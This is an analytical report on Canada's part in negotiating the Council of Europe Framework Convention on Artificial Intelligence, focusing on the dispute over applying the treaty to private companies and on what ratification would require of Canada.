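# Canada and the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence

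## The Convention and Canada's part in negotiating it

The Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence is a Council of Europe treaty and the first international agreement on AI with binding legal force. States that ratify it undertake to keep activities involving AI systems, from design to retirement, consistent with human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe adopted the text on 17 May 2024, after two years of talks among its 46 member states, the European Union and 11 non-member states, including Canada. Canada signed the treaty in February 2025, but signing alone does not bind it to the treaty's full obligations.

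### The Council of Europe and its observer states

The Council of Europe is an intergovernmental organisation founded in 1949 and based in Strasbourg. It is separate from the European Union, although its 46 members include all 27 EU countries, along with others such as the United Kingdom, Norway, Türkiye and Ukraine. The EU can pass regulations that apply directly in every EU country, such as its AI Act of 2024, but the Council of Europe cannot legislate for its members. It drafts treaties, which bind only the governments that choose to join them. Its best-known treaty is the European Convention on Human Rights. *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation* (Hoxtell, 2025), an interview-based study of the AI negotiations, notes that Council of Europe treaties on cybercrime and data protection have also gained ground outside Europe.

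Canada cannot become a member of the Council of Europe because the organisation's founding Statute reserves membership for European states. Since 1996 it has been an observer state, which may take part in the organisation's work but not vote. The Parliamentary Assembly, made up of members of national parliaments, supported Canada's application. Its opinion, *Application by Canada for observer status with the Council of Europe* (1996), cited the country's historical ties with Europe and the Council of Europe conventions it had already ratified.

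The rules appear in the Council of Europe's *Observers* (2009), a compendium of texts on observer status. Canada may appoint a permanent observer in Strasbourg and send representatives to any expert committee that is open to all member states. It may attend conferences of specialised ministers if the host invites it. Since 2006 it has also been able to observe the regular meetings of the Ministers' Deputies, the ambassadors who handle the organisation's business between ministerial sessions. The members can still exclude observers when they wish. Observer status does not give Canada a seat on the Committee of Ministers, the body of foreign ministers that adopts treaties. Canada's Parliament sends six observers to the Parliamentary Assembly, where, according to the Council of Europe's *Canada // Observer State*, they may speak with the president's permission but may not vote.

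### From preparatory committee to adopted treaty

The Council of Europe first set up a preparatory body, the Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence, which examined from 2019 to 2021 whether a treaty was feasible and what it might contain. The Council of Europe's *CAHAI Composition* (2022) lists 129 participants: 47 member states (then including Russia), six observer states, 24 of the organisation's own bodies, nine international organisations, 26 internet companies, and 17 human rights, civil society and academic groups. As an observer, Canada could speak, submit written proposals and join working groups, but the member states made the decisions.

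In December 2020 the preparatory committee published a feasibility study that favoured a new binding treaty over a voluntary instrument. Respondents to a public consultation in 2021 broadly supported that choice but, Hoxtell reports, already disagreed about whether to regulate private companies directly. The committee's final report, in December 2021, set out the basic elements of the later text.

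A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence (the Committee on AI) took over in January 2022 to negotiate the treaty. Its terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2021), gave each member state one vote. They named Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico and the United States among those that could send representatives at their own expense and without a vote. The EU, as an organisation, had no vote either. The deadline was 15 November 2023.

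The committee missed its deadline by four months. The European Commission wanted a treaty that would not conflict with the AI Act, which was still under debate, and according to Hoxtell, Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a negotiating mandate in November 2022. Serious negotiations began only in the spring of 2023. The committee published a consolidated working draft that July, completed a second reading in December, and finished the text at its tenth plenary meeting, on 11–14 March 2024. The foreign ministers of the Council of Europe's 46 member states adopted it on 17 May, a decision in which Canada had no part.

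### The closed drafting group

In September 2022 the Committee on AI created a drafting group to prepare the text and limited it to "potential Parties" (Council of Europe, *List of Decisions*, 2022), which in practice meant states and the EU. Companies and civil society organisations, which had worked alongside governments in the preparatory committee, could attend the plenary meetings but not those of the drafting group.

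Canada and the United Kingdom spoke in support of the United States' proposal for the closed group, according to *Third Meeting of the Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* (2023). The International Chamber of Commerce, a business federation that held observer status, sent this account to its members. The account also says that the committee never formally approved the proposal by consensus and that the minutes wrongly presented it as approved.

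In January 2023 the committee upheld the exclusion of civil society organisations from its drafting group. Several of them, including AlgorithmWatch, Fair Trials and the Center for AI and Digital Policy, had written to the chair, the Swiss diplomat Thomas Schneider, asking to join the group or at least observe it. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) for that session records that four member states favoured closer observation. Schneider answered that civil society had already contributed heavily through the preparatory committee, and that openness did not require every discussion to be open to everyone. As a compromise, he proposed that a plenary meeting precede and follow each drafting session, and that all participants receive the new text, with reasons for the changes, and be able to propose amendments. The committee accepted those terms. By ICC's account, resistance faded once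 the United Kingdom and the EU argued for keeping the group closed.

Officials defended the arrangement as faster and more candid. Hoxtell found that it left outside groups little time to comment on drafts, and that they could not consult their own members because documents were classified. Civil society still won some changes, including language on impact assessments.

Canada had no vote in the committee, which put it in the same position as the other non-voting participants. But under the drafting rule, a place depended on whether a participant could one day join the treaty, so Canada had the same claim to one as France or Germany.

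### Influence without a vote

Canada's place in the negotiations mattered mainly because the member states wanted more than a European treaty. In June 2022 the Ministers' Deputies told the Committee on AI to write a convention open to non-member states. The Council of Europe's *Meeting Report* (2023) on the February 2023 plenary records delegations repeating that they wanted a global instrument. Although the members could have outvoted Canada, Japan and the United States on any clause, they had no way to make those countries sign the treaty.

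Hoxtell describes the resulting bargain as a trade of depth for breadth, since few states beyond Europe would join a precise and demanding treaty but many might join a looser one. The European Commission and many EU governments, including Germany, France and Spain, preferred wide participation. They gave up little by accepting a looser treaty, because the AI Act would bind EU countries to stricter rules anyway. The United States, backed by Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, pressed for flexibility, especially on the duties of private companies.

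It is harder to say how much of this influence was Canada's own. Hoxtell's interviewees described talks dominated by the European Commission and the United States, with Canada in a supporting role. The treaty also did not legally need Canada's signature, because it enters into force once five states ratify it, at least three of them members of the Council of Europe, and all five may be members. Canada could help extend the Convention's reach as one of a small group of non-European democracies. If the whole group had stayed out, the Convention would have been a regional text, but a Canadian refusal alone probably would not have moved the other delegations very far.

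### Canada's delegation and the public record

Four federal departments represented Canada: Global Affairs Canada, the foreign ministry; the Department of Justice, which supplied lawyers; the Treasury Board Secretariat, which oversees the administration of the federal government; and Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, the industry department. The counts below come from the September 2022 list of decisions and two Council of Europe documents, *List of Participants* (2023) for the December 2023 plenary and *List of Participants* (2024) for the plenary that completed the text.

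| Department | September 2022 | December 2023 | March 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global Affairs Canada, including the mission to the United Nations | 2 | 5 | 6 |
| Justice | 2 | 4 | 4 |
| Treasury Board Secretariat | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Innovation, Science and Economic Development | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Department not given | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Total | 7 | 13 | 14 |

The delegation doubled, and four people appear on all three lists: two from the foreign service, one from Justice and one from the Treasury Board Secretariat. The government evidently took the talks seriously. By the end, ten of the fourteen delegates were diplomats or lawyers, and the industry department sent a single analyst. The number of delegates is weak evidence of policy, though, and the lists do not show who spoke or what instructions the delegates had.

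The committee's own reports for January and February 2023 attribute no statement to Canada, and the omission is deliberate. At the February meeting, Schneider complained that participants had leaked documents and the positions of named delegations, and argued that negotiators must be able to take positions without being quoted in public. The Council of Europe recorded that the secretariat then raised the classification of the committee's papers from "restricted" to "confidential". Most of what outsiders know about Canada's stance therefore comes from leaks, interviews and observers such as the ICC.

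One Canadian appearance is publicly documented. In January 2023, a speaker from the Treasury Board joined speakers from the United States and the European Commission at a side event Japan hosted on managing AI risks. ICC reported that several delegations later cited the event in the plenary as a reason to consider carefully how national and international frameworks would fit together.

After the talks ended, the government described its role in general terms. *Canada signs the Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Global Affairs Canada's news release on the signing, states that Canada played "a constructive role" and advanced its priorities, "including respect for international law", but does not identify any clause that Canada proposed or changed. The Convention does include international law as a condition on its national security exemption, but Hoxtell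 credits that wording to civil society. Canada may have supported the wording, though nothing public shows that it did.

### The public consultation

The federal government asked Canadians for their views on the draft convention between 27 November 2023 and 10 January 2024. The Government of Canada's *Share your views* (2023) invited comments from businesses of every size, investors, financial institutions, unions, universities, think tanks, Indigenous groups, equity-seeking groups, civil society organisations and students. The government asked in particular how the rights and obligations in the draft might affect people in Canada. It said it had also approached provinces and territories, First Nations, Inuit and Métis partners, and expert stakeholders.

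The consultation's timing limited what it could achieve. It opened eight days before the December plenary, when the committee was completing its second reading. Digital Watch's *9th Meeting of Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAI)* notes that the committee decided at that meeting to publish the resulting draft. Anyone who responded in the first week had only the July working draft to go on. The consultation closed 13 days before the January plenary began the third and final reading. Negotiators could still have used the replies on unresolved points, including the treatment of private companies, but the treaty's structure was largely in place.

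People outside government also cannot check whether the replies made a difference, because the government said it would not release them or name those who sent them, citing confidentiality and security. Negotiators often have good reason to hide their bargaining positions while talks continue, but that reason applies less to the views of a trade association or a student group, and it weakens once the talks have ended.

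The invitation also included a reservation that taking part in the negotiations did not automatically mean Canada would adopt the treaty.

### What the Convention requires and what it leaves out

The Convention sets goals for states and leaves them much of the choice of how to meet them. It lists seven principles that apply throughout the life of an AI system: human dignity and individual autonomy, equality and non-discrimination, privacy and data protection, transparency and oversight, accountability and responsibility, reliability, and safe innovation. A state's measures should be proportionate to the risk, so a system that helps decide asylum claims would need stronger measures than one that sorts office mail.

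Three further sets of duties help put the principles into practice. First, people whose human rights an AI system significantly affects must have access to remedies, including enough information to challenge a decision before a competent authority, and people interacting with an AI system should be told so. Second, states must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks to human rights, democracy and the rule of law, and must consider whether some uses call for a moratorium or a ban. Third, each state must have an independent mechanism to oversee compliance at home. A Conference of the Parties, a regular meeting of the states that have joined, follows how the treaty is working.

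The Convention's exemptions are wide. The official adoption statement, reproduced in the Center for AI and Digital Policy's *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024), lists three. The Convention does not cover national defence at all, because the Council of Europe's Statute excludes defence from the organisation's remit. States need not apply the Convention to activities that protect their national security interests, but those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. Research and development is exempt unless testing a system could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

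Europe was more responsible than North America for the national security exemption. American officials wanted the Convention to cover national security uses of AI, partly to make joining uncomfortable for governments that abuse human rights. The European Commission had no mandate to agree, because EU governments had insisted on keeping national security out of the AI Act, and the United States gave way. Hoxtell expects this exemption and the lenient treatment of companies to limit the treaty's effect.

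The Convention applies in full to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For other private companies, Article 3 lets each state choose how to address the risks. This compromise ended the longest dispute of the negotiations.

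## Should the treaty bind private companies? Canada's reported position and its critics

The United States was willing to let the Convention cover companies working for a public authority, such as a contractor that screens visa applications for a ministry. The dispute was about companies acting on their own account, such as a bank that scores loan applicants, an employer that filters CVs or a platform that ranks political posts. Negotiators argued over two ways of handling these companies, and civil society organisations asked for a third.

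| Position | Does the treaty reach companies by default? | What a state may choose | Main supporters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opt-in | No | To extend the treaty to companies | United States, reportedly with Canada, the United Kingdom, Japan and Israel |
| Opt-out | Yes | To exempt companies | European Commission |
| Full coverage | Yes | Nothing | Civil society organisations |

Opt-in and opt-out could have led to the same result, since either would let a government decide whether to apply the Convention to companies. But a government that wants to leave companies out can say nothing under opt-in, while under opt-out it has to exempt them publicly from a human rights treaty.

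### The case for each position

American officials argued that the United States could sign only under an opt-in arrangement. As Hoxtell explains, the Biden administration could direct federal agencies but had little authority over private uses of AI, and Congress was still debating whether to grant more. If it had accepted duties on companies, the administration would have promised something only Congress could deliver. Negotiators also saw opt-in as a way to attract other governments unwilling or politically unable to regulate their companies. A treaty that governs police forces and welfare agencies on several continents might protect more people than a stricter one confined to Europe.

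The limits on executive power explain why the United States could not accept full coverage, but they explain less well why it refused an opt-out, which would have let it exempt companies lawfully. Hoxtell points to the political awkwardness of exempting them openly. Lamont (2024), in *The Council of Europe's draft AI Treaty*, also doubted that the US Senate would ratify any major new human rights treaty. If it did not, the other governments would be weakening the text for a signature that might never become binding.

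Commission officials replied that leaving companies out would "undermine the treaty's effectiveness in regulating AI's impact on society". They wanted the Convention to establish that both companies and public administrations have responsibilities, even if each government kept some freedom over how to enforce them. An opt-out also matched the AI Act, which puts duties on both.

Mario Hernández Ramos, who led Spain's delegation, told a European forum on internet governance in June 2024 that, with the AI Act in place, the private sector was a problem only for countries outside the EU, according to the transcript in EuroDIG's *The Framework Convention on AI and human rights* (2024). The argument was therefore mostly about what obligations countries such as Canada, Japan and the United States would have. This was also a weakness in the Commission's position, because an opt-out might drive away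 the governments it most needed to persuade.

Civil society organisations wanted no exemption for private companies. In ECNL's *Open Letter to Council of Europe Member States* (5 March 2024), a coalition that included Access Now and AlgorithmWatch called on negotiators "to cover equally the public and private sectors". Campaigners argued that most of the risks come from how companies design and use AI.

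Ævarsdóttir (2024), an Icelandic member of the Parliamentary Assembly, made the fullest legal argument for this view a few weeks later in *Draft Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, her report for the Assembly's legal affairs committee. Citing the case law of the European Court of Human Rights and the United Nations Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, she argued that states must protect people against abuses by private actors as well as refrain from abuses themselves. If she is right, a government that exempts companies is setting aside part of a duty it already has. She added that because private firms build and run many AI systems, treating them separately opens a large loophole. In 2020, the Assembly had asked for a treaty that covered private actors and had judged companies' voluntary ethics codes inadequate.

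Her argument is strongest for members of the Council of Europe, because the Court's judgments bind them. Those judgments do not bind Canada, and the UN principles are not a treaty. Under full coverage, a government that could not get the necessary law through its legislature would have had to stay out of the treaty.

### The American proposal and the deadlock

The United States first tried to confine the Convention to public bodies. It proposed the opt-in instead at a plenary meeting in Strasbourg around the start of June 2023. Luca Bertuzzi, a journalist at the news site Euractiv, saw the proposed text and quoted it that month.

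Under the American wording, the Convention would by default cover AI systems designed, developed or used "by or on behalf of the Party", meaning government agencies and their contractors. A party could declare how far the treaty should also apply to other AI systems within its jurisdiction. It could do so when it signed or ratified the treaty, or at any time afterwards.

The clause gave governments wide discretion. A government that never made the optional declaration would have no obligations regarding companies acting on their own behalf. A government could also include only some companies, for example banks and insurers but not social media companies. The clause set no deadline and did not require governments to give reasons.

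Bertuzzi noted that this reversed the usual practice, in which a treaty applies in full unless a state enters a reservation or opts out of some part. The EU opposed the idea. By his account, the Council of Europe's secretariat tolerated it to secure wide participation. He also reported a serious but weakly supported suggestion, from one anonymous source, that the secretariat might be hoping for American money to promote the treaty.

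The law firm Akin reported in *International Treaty on AI Hits Roadblock on Coverage of Private Companies* (2024) that the two sides were still deadlocked when the committee met on 23–26 January 2024, with the American-led group holding to opt-in and the EU to opt-out. Akin thought a resolution before the March plenary depended largely on the EU and the United States, and that failure could endanger the treaty's future as a binding instrument. According to Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations*, the draft then became weaker while the question of whether to cover companies remained open. In March, CADE, a project that supports civil society groups in digital governance, described the treaty as close to collapse in *Tensions rise in Strasbourg as International AI treaty faces US corporate exemption*.

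### The evidence for Canada's position

Several accounts put Canada on the American side. Bertuzzi named Canada, the United Kingdom and Israel in June 2023 as supporters of limiting the treaty to public bodies. Akin's list in early 2024 added Japan. In March, CADE, apparently following a report by Politico, named Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom, and Lamont listed all four countries. In November 2025 Hoxtell wrote that Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom had backed the American position on opt-in. Only Canada and the United Kingdom appear in every list.

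The accounts are probably not independent. Akin and Lamont do not identify a source for their lists and may have taken them from the press. Hoxtell's interviews are the best evidence, because he conducted them for a study of the negotiations and published after the argument was over. However, he cites numbered interviews for many other points but credits this one to his interviews in general, so a reader cannot tell whether it came from a government official or a campaigner. According to the International Chamber of Commerce, Canada had also supported the United States over the closed drafting group. Together, this evidence makes it very likely that Canada favoured opt-in, but it gives little idea of how hard Canada pushed or what else it would have accepted.

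Akin went further, reporting that the United States and its allies, including Canada, had threatened not to sign if the treaty applied to private companies. This claim has much less support, since none of the other accounts attributes such a threat to Canada. Akin's summary is also careless in places. It is dated almost two weeks before the meeting it describes, and it calls the United Kingdom an observer when it is a member state.

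At the June 2024 forum, after the talks had ended, Canada's head of delegation, David Fairchild, said that Canada's job as an observer had been to keep the Convention "as applicable as possible to the greatest number of states". He recalled telling negotiators quite often that the treaty did not depend on the EU's AI Act, which had not always pleased the Commission. He said European law was of no interest to Canada when it signed an international treaty. Canada had spent two years trying to pass a law covering AI, data and privacy, and people disagreed about whether it would succeed before the next election. When a law professor in the audience asked what a binding treaty added if states could leave companies to regulate themselves, Fairchild replied that half a loaf was better than none. EuroDIG published the exchange as a machine transcript, so the exact words may be off.

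He returned to the subject in December at the United Nations' Internet Governance Forum. According to the captions in IGF's *The 1st international treaty on AI and Human Rights* (2024), he said that Canada's legislative basis differs from Europe's and that Canada had "equities", or interests, to protect.

Fairchild was defending a flexible treaty in general, which is compatible with support for opt-in. But he did not mention opt-in on either occasion, or say that Canada had wanted to leave companies out. The federal government's consultation papers are no more specific. *Share your thoughts* says only that the July 2023 draft did not represent the government's positions or views. The case that Canada backed opt-in therefore depends on other people's reports, which do not give Canada's reasons.

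The American reasons do not explain Canada's reported position well. The United States had no comprehensive framework for private-sector AI, whereas the Canadian government had put one before Parliament, the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), and so had less obvious reason to resist regulating companies by treaty. It may not have wanted to promise other countries a law that Parliament had not passed, or it may have cared most about keeping the United States in the treaty, but both explanations are guesses.

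### What the Canadian Bar Association asked for

The Canadian government consulted the public on this question through an online survey about the treaty, which *Notes from the IAPP Canada Managing Director, 11 Aug. 2023* (Klein, 2023) encouraged privacy professionals to answer. The first question was about the outcomes people wanted, and the first topic listed for comment was the treaty's application to the public and private sectors. If Euractiv's report was right, Canada already supported a treaty limited to public bodies by August 2023.

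In an October response, *Council of Europe Treaty Negotiations on Artificial Intelligence* (2023), two sections and a subcommittee of the Canadian Bar Association, which represents 37,000 jurists, said that the treaty must apply to both the public and private sectors. They argued that public bodies owe a heightened duty of care because a customer who dislikes how a business uses AI can go elsewhere, but a citizen cannot pick another government. This is a reason to put stricter duties on the state, but the lawyers did not treat it as a reason to exempt companies.

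They also argued that a common standard would help trade. Under their proposal, a French company that complied with French AI rules could sell its products in Canada without meeting separate Canadian requirements, provided the French rules were consistent with the treaty. Canadian developers would get the same access to European markets. This would work only if governments regulated companies along the treaty's lines, so an opt-in approach would have made it much harder to arrange.

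The lawyers' other requests went further than anything in the main dispute. They wanted the treaty to recognise migrants as a vulnerable group, because immigration authorities increasingly rely on AI and many migrants lack the political rights of citizens. They also asked for criminal as well as civil penalties for serious misuse, and for a moratorium on deepfake technology. They warned that the draft's exception for national security, defence and public safety was extremely broad. On the whole, though, they found the draft compatible with Canadian interests and values, and advised Canada to pass comprehensive legislation reflecting it.

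### The Canadian open letter

By early 2024, Canadian civil society organisations and experts had written to the five federal ministers responsible for innovation, public safety, justice, foreign affairs and the Treasury Board. *Open Letter Urges Government of Canada to Reject Private Sector Carve-Out* is also addressed to Fairchild, officials from all four departments in the delegation, the privacy commissioners and the opposition leaders. The signatories were reacting to reports that Canada was trying to remove safeguards on private-sector AI, so their letter is not separate evidence that it was. CADE's *Canadian civil society and experts rally against private sector carve-outs* gives the fullest summary of their arguments.

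The critics began by arguing, as a constitutional principle, that the same rules should apply to everyone, including the private sector. A job applicant rejected by a biased system suffers much the same harm whether the employer is a ministry or a supermarket. But the principle that everyone is subject to the law does not require identical laws for everyone. Canada already has separate federal privacy statutes for government institutions and businesses.

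CAIDP's *Canada must safeguard human rights from AI risks*, a call for signatures, made the boldest claim. It argued that the delegation would violate the Canadian Charter of Rights and Freedoms, the part of the constitution that protects individual rights, if it took any position short of protecting human rights from AI harms whatever their source. This is difficult to sustain because section 32 applies the Charter to Parliament, the provincial legislatures, and the federal and provincial governments, and does not mention private companies. The Charter does govern the delegation's conduct, since the delegation is part of the government, but the signatories would still have to show that declining an international duty to regulate companies infringes somebody's Charter rights. Canadians would have kept the same rights against their government, and Parliament could still have regulated companies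 at any time. A duty to protect people from private abuses, of the kind Ævarsdóttir found in European case law, would help the argument, but that case law has no force in Canada.

The signatories' argument about Canada's reputation was stronger. Canada had promoted fairness, transparency and accountability in the Global Partnership on AI, an international initiative on responsible AI, and the signatories thought a private-sector exemption contradicted that record. They also questioned how committed the government was to protecting rights at home, where Parliament was considering Bill C-27, the privacy and AI bill that contained AIDA. Canada had no legal obligation to be consistent, but the signatories challenged the government for asking Parliament to accept rules for companies while reportedly helping to keep such rules out of the treaty.

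The signatories' last argument was that Canada's stance could put at risk the EU decision that lets personal data flow to Canadian businesses, along with other data transfer agreements and the wider transatlantic relationship. The EU made that decision because it recognised Canada's privacy protection as equivalent to its own. The danger seems remote, because the decision concerns Canadian privacy law, which opt-in would not have changed. Fairchild also mentioned in June 2024 that Canada had not signed Convention 108+, the Council of Europe's updated data protection treaty, and Canada had still kept its status with the EU.

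### The American industry letter

By contrast, the US trade groups Software and Information Industry Association (SIIA), Chamber of Progress and Developers Alliance urged Antony Blinken, then US secretary of state, not to support binding requirements on the private sector. The title of SIIA's *Tech Industry Coalition Urges Blinken to Resist Private Sector Carveouts* suggests the opposite. The groups were answering a letter from the Center for AI and Digital Policy that opposed any exemption for companies. They feared that the United States would surrender regulatory authority to an unelected European body and lose some of its lead in AI.

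The worry about authority was exaggerated, since each government that ratified a treaty covering companies would still have written and enforced its own rules. The trade groups could more reasonably have complained that the treaty would commit the United States to passing some kind of rules.

Companies with a seat in the committee's plenary meetings, including Meta, Microsoft and IBM, were much calmer. Hoxtell found that they said little, and that their attendance fell sharply after the committee published the July 2023 draft. American companies did not expect new rules from the treaty, and European companies faced the AI Act anyway. Canadian companies had less certainty, because their government's bill was still before Parliament and a treaty that covered them would have added to the pressure to pass it.

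## What the final text would require of Canada

If Canada ratified the Convention, it would have to address the risks from private companies' AI. Article 3, which sets the Convention's scope, lets each party decide how to do this but requires it to tell the Council of Europe what it has decided. Canada would also take on stricter obligations for public bodies.

### Public authorities and their contractors

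Under the Council of Europe's (2024) treaty text, a party "shall apply this Convention" to public authorities and to private actors acting on their behalf. The exemptions for national security, defence and research still hold, but a national government cannot use a declaration to avoid applying the convention elsewhere.

The explanatory report that the Council of Europe (2024) issued with the treaty defines a public authority as any public body at any level, including provincial and municipal ones, and any private person exercising official powers. A company acts on an authority's behalf when the authority delegates responsibilities to it or directs its work, for instance under a contract to provide a public service. A government therefore cannot avoid the Convention by outsourcing. In *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, Stoyanova (2025) traces this rule to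 the general law of state responsibility, under which a state is responsible for the conduct of those it empowers or directs. She expects disputes over what counts as acting on the state's behalf.

Most of the Convention's duties require a party to "adopt or maintain" measures, so existing laws can count. Under the explanatory report, administrative measures can also count, including guidance and circulars that have no legal force. Canada could therefore meet many of its obligations without a new statute.

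The duties on remedies apply only to systems that significantly affect human rights, and each party judges which systems those are. Where AI makes or substantially informs a decision affecting human rights, the drafters expected safeguards such as human review before or after the decision. Risk management has to continue throughout a system's life. It includes monitoring, written records and, where appropriate, testing before first use and after significant changes.

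### Other private companies

For companies acting on their own account, a party "shall address risks and impacts" in a way that conforms with the Convention's object and purpose. It can do this by applying the principles and duties in Chapters II to VI to companies' activities, or by taking "other appropriate measures". Either way, it may not cut back its existing international human rights obligations.

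According to the explanatory report, a government must have measures in place to address the risks, not just acknowledge them, but these measures may be administrative or voluntary and need not include new legislation. The word "voluntary" does not appear in the treaty, and the explanatory report is not an authoritative interpretation. Stoyanova treats it as a supplementary guide to the treaty's meaning. Another party could still argue that a government relying entirely on voluntary codes was not really addressing the risks. No court would settle the argument, because the Convention leaves parties to resolve disputes by negotiation or other peaceful means.

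The treaty places no direct obligations on companies, whichever option their government takes. Stoyanova finds the two options hard to tell apart because both lead to domestic measures that the government designs. In practice, though, a government that applies Chapters II to VI accepts a list of requirements against which others can check its laws: information for affected people, a way to complain, risk assessment and testing. If it promises "other appropriate measures" instead, critics can judge it only against the Convention's general purpose.

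Each party must set out its choice in an Article 3 declaration when it signs or when it deposits its instrument of ratification, and it can amend the declaration at any time. The clause does not prevent a government from moving from full application to something weaker, provided that it still addresses the risks. The drafters expected governments that had not applied the Convention's duties to companies to move toward full application as they developed their regulation of the private sector.

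A party must also report to the Conference of the Parties within two years of joining, and periodically after that, on what it has done about public bodies and private companies.

### Which side won

Hoxtell concludes that the opt-in approach prevailed, so governments may choose whether and how to apply the treaty's obligations to companies. Hoxtell adds that the European Commission secured a requirement that governments state their choice. According to the Council of Europe's adoption statement, however, the treaty covers both the public and private sectors, and parties have two ways of complying when they regulate the private sector.

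The final text adopted neither the opt-in nor the opt-out approach to private companies. Under the American opt-in proposal of June 2023, a government that stayed silent would have had no obligations regarding companies acting on their own account. Article 3 instead places an obligation on every party, and Article 34 forbids all reservations except one for federal states, so Canada could not ratify the Convention and then disregard the AI risks from its banks, employers and online platforms. However, the Convention's detailed duties do not apply to companies by default, as they would have under an opt-out approach.

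Earlier drafts were much stricter. Stoyanova found that the first drafts, from June 2022 and early 2023, covered AI activities by public and private actors alike and gave individuals specific rights, such as human review of a decision. The negotiators had removed both provisions by the July 2023 draft.

The wording therefore supports the Council of Europe's view that the treaty covers companies, and Hoxtell's view that its detailed duties do not apply to them automatically. Hoxtell goes too far in describing most private-sector activity as exempt, but if a government offers only voluntary codes, the practical result may be close to an exemption.

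In April 2024, acting on Ævarsdóttir's report, the Council of Europe's Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the draft did not cover public and private actors "to an equal extent". It thought the compromise, which let each party define its own approach to private actors, was bad for legal certainty. The Assembly urged the organisation's member states to apply Chapters II to VI to companies in full. It also wanted the Conference of the Parties to review compliance closely, and hoped that peer pressure would raise standards over time, including in non-member states. Canada is not a member state, so the appeal for full application was not addressed to it, but it would be subject to peer pressure if it ratified.

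### The first declarations

When Canada signed, it made no declaration under Article 3 on how it would deal with private companies, but it can still make one when it ratifies. Only three of the 21 signatories had made such a declaration, according to Overheid.nl's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, a Dutch government treaty record stored in October 2026.

| Signatory | Declaration | Approach to companies | Laws or measures named |
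|---|---|---|---|
| Norway | September 2024, at signature | Apply Chapters II to VI | None |
| Ukraine | May 2025, at signature | Take other appropriate measures | None |
| European Union | May 2026, at ratification | Apply Chapters II to VI | AI Act; other EU law may contribute |
| Canada | None | Not declared | None |

Norway accepted the most demanding option in a single sentence. Ukraine chose the more flexible one and largely repeated the words of Article 3, without naming a law, an agency or a programme. A party is supposed to specify how it intends to meet its obligation, and Ukraine's text contains very little about that. If other governments accept it, Canada could satisfy the formal requirement with an equally short statement.

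The EU's declaration is more informative. It uses the AI Act to apply the Convention's duties to private actors that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there. The Act, for example, classes systems that assess individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk and sets detailed requirements for them. Even full application has limits. The EU did not promise new rules for companies, so the protection people receive will depend mainly on what the AI Act covers and how well regulators enforce it.

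Canada has no comparable law to name. It could copy Norway's wording, but would then have to make sure that Canadian law gave effect to each duty.

### One screening tool in three settings

Suppose a tool scores loan applicants and recommends whom to refuse. A federal department uses it for a public loan programme, a contractor uses it to process applications for that department, and a private bank uses it for its own customers. The same faulty score could lead to a refusal in all three cases.

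#### The federal department

The Convention would apply in full. If the tool significantly affects human rights, for instance by disadvantaging an ethnic group, Canada would have to ensure that applicants could get enough information to contest a refusal and could complain to a competent authority. It would also need measures to assess the tool's risks and monitor its results.

The Directive on Automated Decision-Making, a Treasury Board policy in force since 2019, already contains much of what the convention would require of Canada. Before using an automated decision system, a department must complete an Algorithmic Impact Assessment, a questionnaire that places the system at one of four impact levels, and publish the results. The Directive also requires departments to give notice that they use automation, explain decisions, test for bias, monitor outcomes and tell people how to challenge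 a decision. At the two highest impact levels, a human must make the final decision.

Other laws add to these protections. Under the Privacy Act, applicants can ask for the personal information a department holds about them and complain to the Privacy Commissioner. The Canadian Human Rights Act prohibits discrimination in federal services, and the Charter binds the department directly.

The Directive is a policy that the Treasury Board can change without going to Parliament. That alone would not put Canada in breach, since the explanatory report accepts administrative measures. The bigger problem is that the Directive covers federal departments but not provinces, municipalities or Crown corporations, which the federal government owns. If the Business Development Bank of Canada, a Crown corporation, used the same tool, the bank would probably count as a public authority under the Convention's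 broad definition, but the Directive would not apply to it.

Canada would also need to address oversight, because Article 26 requires the independent bodies that oversee compliance to have enough powers, expertise and resources. The Treasury Board Secretariat, which administers the Directive, is part of the government. The Privacy Commissioner and the Canadian Human Rights Commission are independent, but each works under its own statute. The Convention allows several bodies to share the task, so Canada could designate both, though it might have to widen their powers.

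#### The contractor

The Convention would require the same protection here as in the department, because the contractor is making decisions on the department's behalf.

Canadian law reaches a similar result less directly. The Directive places its duties on the department, not the company, so the department must still carry out the assessment and make sure applicants receive explanations. For this it needs contract terms that let it inspect and test the tool and obtain records from the company. The Privacy Act continues to cover information under the department's control, even when the contractor handles it. The Supreme Court of Canada held in *Eldridge* (1997) that the Charter can also apply to a private body that carries out a specific government programme.

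An applicant could therefore still hold the government responsible. But a badly drafted contract might leave the department unable to explain a score because the supplier treats the model as a trade secret. Canada would need to prevent this to comply with the Convention, since outsourcing does not reduce its duty to give people enough information to contest a decision.

#### The private bank

The result here would depend on Canada's declaration. If Canada applied Chapters II to VI to companies, it would have to give the bank's customers protections comparable to those of the department's applicants. If it chose other measures, it would have more freedom but could not ignore the case. The drafters named decisions on creditworthiness among the uses of AI that could harm human rights.

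The main federal privacy law for businesses, the Personal Information Protection and Electronic Documents Act (PIPEDA), regulates how the bank collects and uses personal information. Customers can ask to see their information, correct errors and complain to the Privacy Commissioner, who can investigate and make recommendations but cannot order the bank to comply. The Canadian Human Rights Act also covers banks, so a customer can bring a discrimination complaint if the tool treats people worse because of their race, sex or disability.

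These laws give a customer some remedy after the harm, but only if the customer suspects what happened. Neither law specifically requires the bank to assess an AI tool before using it, to tell customers that the tool scored them, or to explain the score. Canada has no federal statute devoted to companies' use of AI.

### What AIDA would have changed

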